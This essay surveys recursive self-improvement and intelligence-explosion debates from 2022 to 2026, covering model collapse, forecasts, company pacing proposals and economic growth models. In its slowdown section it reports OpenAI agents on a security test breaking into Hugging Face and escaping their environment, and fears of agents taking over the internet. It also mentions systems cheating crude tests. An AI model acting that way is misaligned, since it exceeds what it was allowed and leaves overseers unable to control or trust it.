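Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models can deteriorate when each version is trained on text from the previous one, without any outside judge. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and later models became repetitive or nonsensical. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers called this process model collapse.

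Random sampling alone can cause part of the problem. Suppose each of 100 rare facts appears, on average, in one of every 1,000 sentences a model writes. The model writes 1,000 sentences, and the next model learns only from those. Each fact has about a 37% chance of not appearing in them, in which case the next model never learns it and cannot pass it on.

| Generation | Rare facts lost, on average |
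|---|---|
| 1 | 37 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 10 | 84 |

By the tenth generation, each surviving fact appears on average about six times as often as it should. The models may still write fluently, so the loss is easy to miss. Larger samples slow the loss, and real text can reverse it. If 100 of every 1,000 training sentences come from the original source, a lost fact has about a 10% chance of returning each generation. In one of Shumailov's experiments, keeping 10% of the original data left only minor degradation.

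### Can a language model improve without an outside signal?

In January 2026, Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argued that model collapse makes a near-term singularity impossible with language models alone. His model divides each generation's training data into a share α of real data and a share 1 − α that the previous model wrote. If P is the real distribution of text and Q is the model's, the next model trains on

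αP + (1 − α)Q

Suppose α stays at 10% and each model learns the mixture perfectly. The difference between the model and reality then shrinks by 10% a generation, and after 22 generations about a tenth remains. Real models also make random errors. With 10% real data, the typical accumulated error levels off at 2.3 times the error from one generation. With no real data, it keeps growing and reaches about ten times the one-generation error after 100 generations.

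Zenil assumes that a truly autonomous system must let α fall towards zero. His conclusion largely follows for a system that then learns only by imitating itself. But developers can keep the original data, and a system without a human supervisor can still collect new data from the world.

The model also defines improvement as coming closer to P, which he describes as authentic data such as human writing and images. This is a poor measure of progress beyond human ability, because a chess program that exactly matched the distribution of human games would make human mistakes. AlphaZero became stronger by playing differently from humans.

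Zenil's argument also relies on a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. But computation can make existing information usable. For example, the axioms of arithmetic already determine which theorems follow from them, yet mathematicians learn something when they prove one.

He anticipated the AlphaZero example and replied that AlphaZero had a perfect judge in the rules of the game, while language, reasoning and the physical world have none. A judge that is itself a trained model may also decay, and systems can cheat on a crude test. He therefore limited his impossibility claim to problems whose right answers are not built into a formal, executable system. This excludes much of programming and mathematics, and some AI research, since a computer can measure how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts new text. A judge can also be useful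 without being perfect. The Darwin Gödel Machine had noisy scores on a limited set of tasks, and its best agent still did better on tests it had never seen.

A more careful revision of Zenil's paper treats collapse as one possible outcome and says that a system could be highly autonomous if it kept seeking outside evidence. It also describes an experiment in which learning systems tried to identify short hidden programs from part of the programs' output. A system that trained on its own predictions ended with 54% accuracy on new output and identified 2% of the programs. One that checked randomly chosen predictions against the real program reached 99% accuracy and identified 88%. A third, which chose which predictions to check, identified every program and needed fewer rounds on average. All three were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so consistency alone could not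 show which were learning.

Tests, proofs and experiments can all supply the missing signal, but each has limits:

- **Tests** are quick and cheap, but a program may pass them without doing what its designers wanted.
- **Proofs** can establish that a statement is true, but somebody still has to choose a useful statement and express it correctly.
- **Experiments** can provide entirely new information, but they take time and may be badly designed.

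The need for an outside signal is therefore a weaker obstacle than Zenil first claimed. A program can still improve itself, but only as fast as its changes can be reliably checked. Testing a faster piece of code takes seconds, while testing a new training method may require a long training run.

### Which systems became better at improving?

A system can keep scoring higher even if its method of improvement never changes, so a better final score does not prove that it has become better at making improvements. Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later improver identical copies of a system and the same budget. If the later improver produces the better result, it is better at improving that system.

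A review of 114 studies of self-improving systems found that 90 described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four compared earlier and later improvers on the same starting system with equal budgets. The later improver did better in three, and the fourth had mixed results. In the clearest example, MetaRSI's original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points, and its updated improver raised an identical copy's score by 7.2. This is good evidence for one step of strong self-improvement, but not for a series of growing steps. Another study found that improvers from later rounds did better on the same starting agent, but it did not establish that their budgets were equal.

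| System | Better at its task? | Better at improving? |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Yes | A little, until it stalled |
| Gödel machine | No full version exists | Only in theory |
| AlphaZero | Yes | No, its learning rule stayed fixed |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | Slightly, through faster training of Gemini |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Probably, since it outperformed a version with a fixed improver |
| Karpathy's loop | Yes | No, the research agent stayed the same |
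| *Hyperagents* | Its designers claim so | Unclear, because its transfer test moved both agents together |
| MetaRSI | Yes | Yes, in one direct comparison |

Researchers also rarely check whether a successful run was a fluke. Only 22% of the 90 studies repeated the whole loop and evaluated the results independently.

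## How generative AI changed the idea, 2022 to 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own tools but could not change the language model inside it. Improving a leading language model takes a vast amount of human writing, months of training and very expensive data centres, so only a few companies can do it. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, people who expected an intelligence explosion increasingly looked for it inside such companies.

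### From one program to a whole laboratory

The seed AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001 would understand and edit its own code. Language models are poorly suited to this because what they have learned is spread over billions of weights that nobody can yet read and correct line by line. The practical way to get a better model is to train the existing one further or train a new one. Any loop of self-improvement therefore depends on the company that trains the models. Its models write code, run experiments, produce training data and check results, and the company uses this work to build a model that can do more of it.

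Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the new loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. More efficient software would let the same computers run more of these AI researchers. At the current pace of improvement, their number would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of human researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

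This picture is closer to Solomonoff's community of human and machine researchers than to a program alone in a basement. Self-improvement can start gradually, as AI does a larger share of the work, so it may have no clear beginning. It also depends on things that software cannot quickly replace. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, and that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. The shortage matters less in mathematics and programming, where models can learn from their own checked attempts.

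A laboratory is also easier to find and inspect than a program that could run anywhere. But outsiders may not know what its models are doing, because companies use new systems internally before releasing them.

### How the question became public in 2023

A week after GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI.

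The signatories asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The question combines several fears. Machines might outnumber and outsmart people without replacing them, and people might become obsolete as workers while keeping political power. None of these outcomes requires an intelligence explosion, and Butler had not imagined one in his 1863 letter.

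No leading laboratory paused. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement was short enough for people with very different views to agree on, but it did not explain how extinction might happen or propose a policy.

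Another signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make these models possible. He had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

Hinton changed his mind partly because digital minds can share what they learn. Thousands of copies of a model can each study something different and then combine the changes to their weights, while people have to explain things to one another. This gives a group of AIs doing research an advantage over human researchers, even if no single copy is more intelligent than they are.

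### Four accounts of what happens next

Four widely read accounts start from roughly the same technology and reach very different conclusions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the blog post *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025.

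| Account | What drives change | Pace | Place left for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Many copies of an automated researcher improve algorithms | Automated researchers by about 2027, then ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less | The US government takes charge and competes with China |
| *AI 2027* | Each generation of AI speeds up research on the next | From an expert programmer to superintelligence within about a year | Machines kill everyone in one ending, and a small committee controls them in the other |
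| Altman | AI research, robots and investment reinforce one another | Very fast, but each step soon feels routine | People adapt and find new kinds of work |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | People invent, apply and adopt AI, as they did electricity | Decades for the largest effects | People and organisations stay in control |

Aschenbrenner based his date on two trends. He estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, together multiplying a model's effective computing power about tenfold a year. If this continued, he thought, models could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and companies would then run perhaps a hundred million automated researchers. This last step is much less certain than the trends, because it assumes the researchers could keep making discoveries without a matching increase in computers for their experiments.

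The *AI 2027* scenario partly allows for that problem. In March 2027 its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, but algorithmic progress is only about four times as fast, because programming is not the only limit on research. By September a better system makes a year of progress every week. The scenario is useful because readers can compare its details with events. In it, AI help roughly doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the evaluation group METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the scenario's most dramatic predictions are for dates still to come.

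Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them. Hospitals, for example, cannot replace their procedures as quickly as a company can release a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They predict that people will remain in control of AI, and that controlling it will make up a growing part of their jobs.

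Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that an AI breakthrough would transform the whole economy within months, but a weaker reason to doubt rapid progress inside an AI company, which can use its own new model almost at once. The two forecasts could both be partly right, because a laboratory might automate its research while hospitals and factories changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as a median outcome and do not claim to know what would follow it.

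Altman accepts much of Aschenbrenner's mechanism but expects people to cope. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, adding that the change was less strange than it seemed it should be. He argued that people would adapt because they care about one another much more than about machines. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that things would clearly go badly by default. Altman did say that developers must first solve the problem of making AI act as people want, which nobody has yet done.

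### What AI researchers believe

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at six leading AI venues about the idea. It received 2,778 replies, from about 15% of those contacted. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

The survey asked roughly 300 participants how likely they thought it was that an argument about an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument says that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that in under five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

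Slightly more than half of the respondents gave the argument at least an about even chance of being correct, but fewer than a third called it likely or quite likely. The question was about what could happen if AI did nearly all research, so a respondent might accept the argument and still think such automation is a century away. The results are therefore not forecasts of an explosion, though they are often mistaken for them. The question also covered technology in general, so someone who expects AI research to speed up tenfold but medicine and manufacturing to lag might reasonably reject the argument.

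Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Most expected AI to progress from a programming assistant to a collaborator that handles parts of a project, and eventually a system that runs the whole research cycle. One professor predicted that companies would then try to remove people from the process because humans would be the bottleneck.

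Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when AI research would be automated and whether explosive progress would follow, with academics more sceptical than people at leading companies. Company researchers may be better informed because they can see unreleased systems, but they also work among people whose plans depend on rapid progress, so their greater confidence is hard to interpret.

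The interviews cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through publications on self-improvement or suggestions from earlier participants. Researchers who considered the subject unimportant were less likely to be invited or to accept.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Selling such a system would help a company's rivals and use computers it could devote to its own research, but companies also need the revenue and investors that a release could bring. Many interviewees worried about progress speeding up in secret and about the power this would give a few organisations.

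### Companies set dates for automated researchers

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an AI system with the research ability of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that when the first date came, the company said its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. The second target is much harder because an intern completes tasks chosen by someone else, while the AI systems in a laboratory without human researchers would also have to choose worthwhile questions and notice when an approach had failed.

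Leaders at Anthropic forecast similar dates. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously (quoted in Lockwood, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

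Anthropic's formal account, *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, was more cautious. It considers three futures. AI might remain below the best human engineers, speed up engineering while people keep control of research, or become fully self-improving. Anthropic judged the second most likely, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In the third, Tom's Hardware explains, the pace of improvement would depend almost entirely on available computing power, and people would move to oversight and checking.

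These statements are evidence of what the companies are trying to do. They are more than advertising, because the companies are spending enormous sums on the attempt and have begun to warn about what would happen if it worked. They are weaker evidence that the companies will succeed, since impressive targets also attract staff and investment.

### The argument over slowing down

In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown, and critics attacked it. According to Outlook Business, David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, complained that the company warned of catastrophe and then "race[d] ahead anyway". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the call was insincere and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk, for one, would never agree.

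Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought recursive self-improvement should be opened up to as many people as possible. He argued that a company that really wanted to slow down would stop using its best model for its own research. Limiting only public access is a weak way to slow down, because the model could still speed up research inside the company. Howard's alternative would spread power more widely, but it would also give more groups the means to start a dangerous loop of self-improvement.

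Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. He was also alarmed that in July, OpenAI agents taking a security test had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

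He proposed three measures:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He thought researchers could learn this from current models, so an extra year or two would now be valuable. This is a reasonable purpose for a pause, but it creates a difficulty because models become more useful for safety research as they become more dangerous.

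Altman and Musk both supported the call, although Musk expected companies to continue their research while withholding new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Governments were less willing. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

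On 28 September Chan and colleagues published their paper on the intelligence explosion. The 22 authors included Hinton, Bengio, Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the company employees among them signed in a personal capacity, so their employers are not committed to the paper's recommendations.

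The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. It treats full automation of AI research within a few years as a serious possibility, but says that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. Diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate and slow training runs could all hold progress back. The paper describes the evidence on computing power as mixed, and direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs as lacking.

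They also doubt that a superhuman AI would necessarily transform technology quickly, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They still want governments to act early, because an intelligence explosion could be over before lawmakers finished debating it. They recommend inspectors inside companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI does, possible limits on the rate of progress, and ways to shut down dangerous experiments. The inspections and reports would be useful even without an explosion, because they would provide data that outsiders now lack.

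### A speed limit on the loop

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned his proposal into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but called for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait before using a new leading model to help build its successors. Global News reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

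A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, which is the length of one cycle of self-improvement. If every model had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, 26 generations would multiply capability by about 67 million, while four to six would multiply it by 16 to 64.

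Either limit would rule out singular growth like that in Solomonoff's model, but the shorter wait would still permit an enormous explosion. At present that wait probably changes little, because training a large model takes months anyway and the company can keep using older models in the meantime. It would matter only if each generation took days or weeks.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would recognise that it could not. He adds that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Representative Greg Casar wants to go much further. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

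### What the word "singularity" still adds

Altman had dropped the qualification "gentle" by July 2026. He told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Musk made the same claim on social media after the Hugging Face attack. Brian Jackson, an analyst at the Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He said the agents had escaped their test environment but were still pursuing a task people had given them, could not sustain themselves, and stopped when OpenAI shut them down.

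Jackson's standard is stricter than some definitions, since machines could take progress out of human control without inventing their own goals. But Altman's standard is too loose to be useful. If a singularity can begin while daily life continues as usual and companies can still postpone their next model, almost any new AI ability could count as evidence for it.

In 2026 the industry increasingly spoke of recursive self-improvement instead. This term better describes what happens inside a laboratory, because researchers can ask whether one model speeds up work on the next. "Superintelligence" better describes the machine that might result. Neither term covers the effect on people's ability to foresee and steer what happens to them.

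A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed knew that people mocked the older word but defended it, being unable to picture the world after a system had begun improving itself very quickly. "I view it as an event horizon," the researcher said. This use keeps Vinge's main idea without requiring infinite intelligence or assuming that speed is the cause. Even if AI progressed steadily, people might lose the ability to steer their future as economies and states gradually stopped depending on them, which is called gradual disempowerment.

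## Economic and mathematical models of the feedback loop, 2023 to 2026

A company that automated AI research would gain a vast workforce, but the remaining problems would keep getting harder. Progress would speed up or slow down depending on which effect is stronger. The economist Charles Jones published a model of both effects in 1995, and much recent work adapts it to AI. Cunningham and colleagues credit Tom Davidson's 2023 report, which centred on computing power, with an early formal model of an AI take-off.

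### The growth equation

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and L for research labour. A company's software is more efficient if it can train an equally good model with less computing. By this measure progress has been fast. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Jones's equation for the speed of progress is

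dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because they repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the team's progress is slower than exponential. At a β of 1, for example, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Industries have kept up exponential growth by hiring more and more researchers, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips.

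Now suppose that AI does all the research. With C for computing power, the amount of AI labour is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Solomonoff took essentially the same step in 1985. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the shape of growth depends only on the exponent r = 1 + λ − β. When λ exceeds β, r is above 1 and growth is singular, because the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. When λ equals β, growth is exponential, and when λ is less than β, growth is slower than exponential.

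Some papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β instead. That ratio is also greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so the threshold is the same, but its value usually differs from the exponent's. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2.

In the simplest version of the equation, dA/dt = A^r, a small difference in r can greatly change how A grows. The table starts from A = 1.

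| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the three cases are hard to tell apart. After four years, the highest value is about 165 times the lowest.

Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, in which the machines become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, but no more intelligent. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since the AI workforce could also spend its time making better researchers.

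### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers cannot observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from historical data. If research effort grows by a steady percentage a year, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. A field in which effort and efficiency both triple every year therefore has a ratio of 1.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed such evidence in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the survey found returns high enough to make singular growth possible, though the evidence was imperfect and varied by context. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked the same question about a company that has fully automated its AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the historical estimates in both the survey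 and Eth and Davidson's work imply that software progress would not accelerate by itself if research labour stayed fixed. Jones's model also predicts this, but the finding leaves open what happens once better software supplies more labour.

According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues used central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a ratio of about 1.39. At that ratio, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the first nine take about seventeen months in total. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, and all the remaining doublings together would take less than two months.

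A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed at 1.39, the same calculation would reach infinity after about 26 months instead of 19. The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but the date also depends on the sizes of λ and β.

Li and colleagues also mention an estimate that puts the ratio between 0.73 and 2.09 with 90% probability. They fitted an illustrative probability distribution to that range and found a 74% chance that the ratio exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait until infinity is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite because a ratio barely above 1 means an enormously long wait, so even someone certain that the loop would eventually run away could not give a sensible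 average date for it.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the ratio at 1, using a published estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and assuming that research inputs also triple. Other estimates of the yearly improvement range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. If inputs triple, those figures give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1. The estimates differ partly because they measure somewhat different things, but with a range this wide, it is hard to place AI research confidently on either side of the threshold.

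### More copies or better researchers

The standard model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. It implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible.

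Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. He assumes that research needs all its tasks, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little on another.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and computing power is unlimited. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli uses, research capacity rises at most about sixfold, as people move to the other half. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. The bottleneck arithmetic behind Thorstad's objection allows only a tenfold gain in the second case, because it assumes that more work on one task cannot make up for less on another.

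If only capability improves, the company has too few machine researchers to take advantage of it. If a company's computers can do only as much research as its staff, AI can at most double its research capacity, even if it can do every task. An explosion needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

Tadepalli measures two returns to research, one for efficiency and one for capability. The efficiency return is above 1 if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the work that the computers can do, and the capability return is above 1 if it more than doubles the ceiling set by the human-only tasks. He takes efficiency from published studies. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts.

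| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both central estimates pass, but progress accelerated towards infinity in only 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning everything else would remove 24%. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, so Tadepalli considers it the likelier bottleneck.

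He also assumes that the relation between research effort and each kind of progress stays the same however advanced AI becomes. His computers only run AI researchers. He leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and carry out experiments, which a company may run short of first.

### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

AI research consists largely of running experiments on computers. A million automated researchers sharing the computers of a present-day laboratory might have excellent ideas but be unable to test most of them. But better researchers might choose experiments more carefully, or learn from small models what others can learn only from large ones.

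Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more researchers can make up for a lack of computers. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the result. If σ is 0.5, and labour and computing start out equal and are weighted equally, even an infinite number of researchers would only double effective research effort.

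Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for singular growth in a loop with fixed computing power. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and λ must exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, λ must be larger still, because only labour's share of the research effort grows. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of people could then cause an explosion without any AI labour, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

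The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, analysed in two ways.

| What researchers combine with their own work | Estimated σ | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | The two are substitutes, so an explosion is possible |
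| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | The two are complements, so computing stops the loop |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that cannot replace each other at all.

The opposite answers come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks as if they were substituting computing for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment nearly their size rose faster than salaries. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that the experiments were necessary.

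Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The second depends on a very rough assumption. They took the ratio of research to training computing from one press report on OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Both estimates also use total staff numbers, because the data did not separate researchers from other employees.

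The second result might not hold for automated researchers even if it is right about the past. It depends on the assumption that experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models to be informative about them. If AI systems could draw reliable conclusions from ever smaller experiments, the same computers could run more experiments.

Another possible limit is that some algorithms work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this has been true of much recent progress. If it remains true, a company that automated its research but could not get more computers would eventually find algorithms that it lacked the computing power to use. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected their computing power to keep growing. A shortage might lead them to look for different ones.

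### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know exactly how labour and computing combine. They follow a single improvement round the loop and ask whether it comes back larger. For progress to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, the following product has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability)

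They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. If the return to research is 1, research effort must double for efficiency to double. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain in capability at least doubles research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

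They estimate the actual effect at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Passing the test would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

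They conclude that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger and might pass the threshold soon. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the effect would be only about 4% a point. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and an effect of 9% would exceed it. The conclusion is therefore less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, and it depends on the same rate of efficiency progress that most influences Tadepalli's result.

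Passing the test for a while would not guarantee an explosion. AI may speed up some parts of model development much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. Such a spurt ends when the parts that AI has not sped up limit overall progress. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

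Revenue could sustain the feedback loop even if software improvements alone would not. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which produce more capable AI. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analysed such connected loops in a 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Cunningham and colleagues adapted its method and showed that acceleration depends on the loops' combined strength, so loops too weak to cause an explosion individually could cause one together. The loops that pass through the wider economy are slower, because data centres and chip factories take time to build.

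### Ord's correction: improvement comes in steps

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain in A immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI model before it can do any research. Ord argues that the standard models go wrong by leaving out this generation time.

Suppose A increases by A² in each generation and every generation takes a year. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at a finite date. In the stepwise version, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite after any number of years, because only finitely many steps have taken place and each added a finite amount. Changing the rule for the size of the steps would not make A infinite. To reach infinity by a certain date, the loop has to complete infinitely many steps before then.

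Ord's theorem states exactly when that happens. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the steps continue.

Shorter and shorter generations are not enough to meet the first condition. If the first generation takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. If the first takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years.

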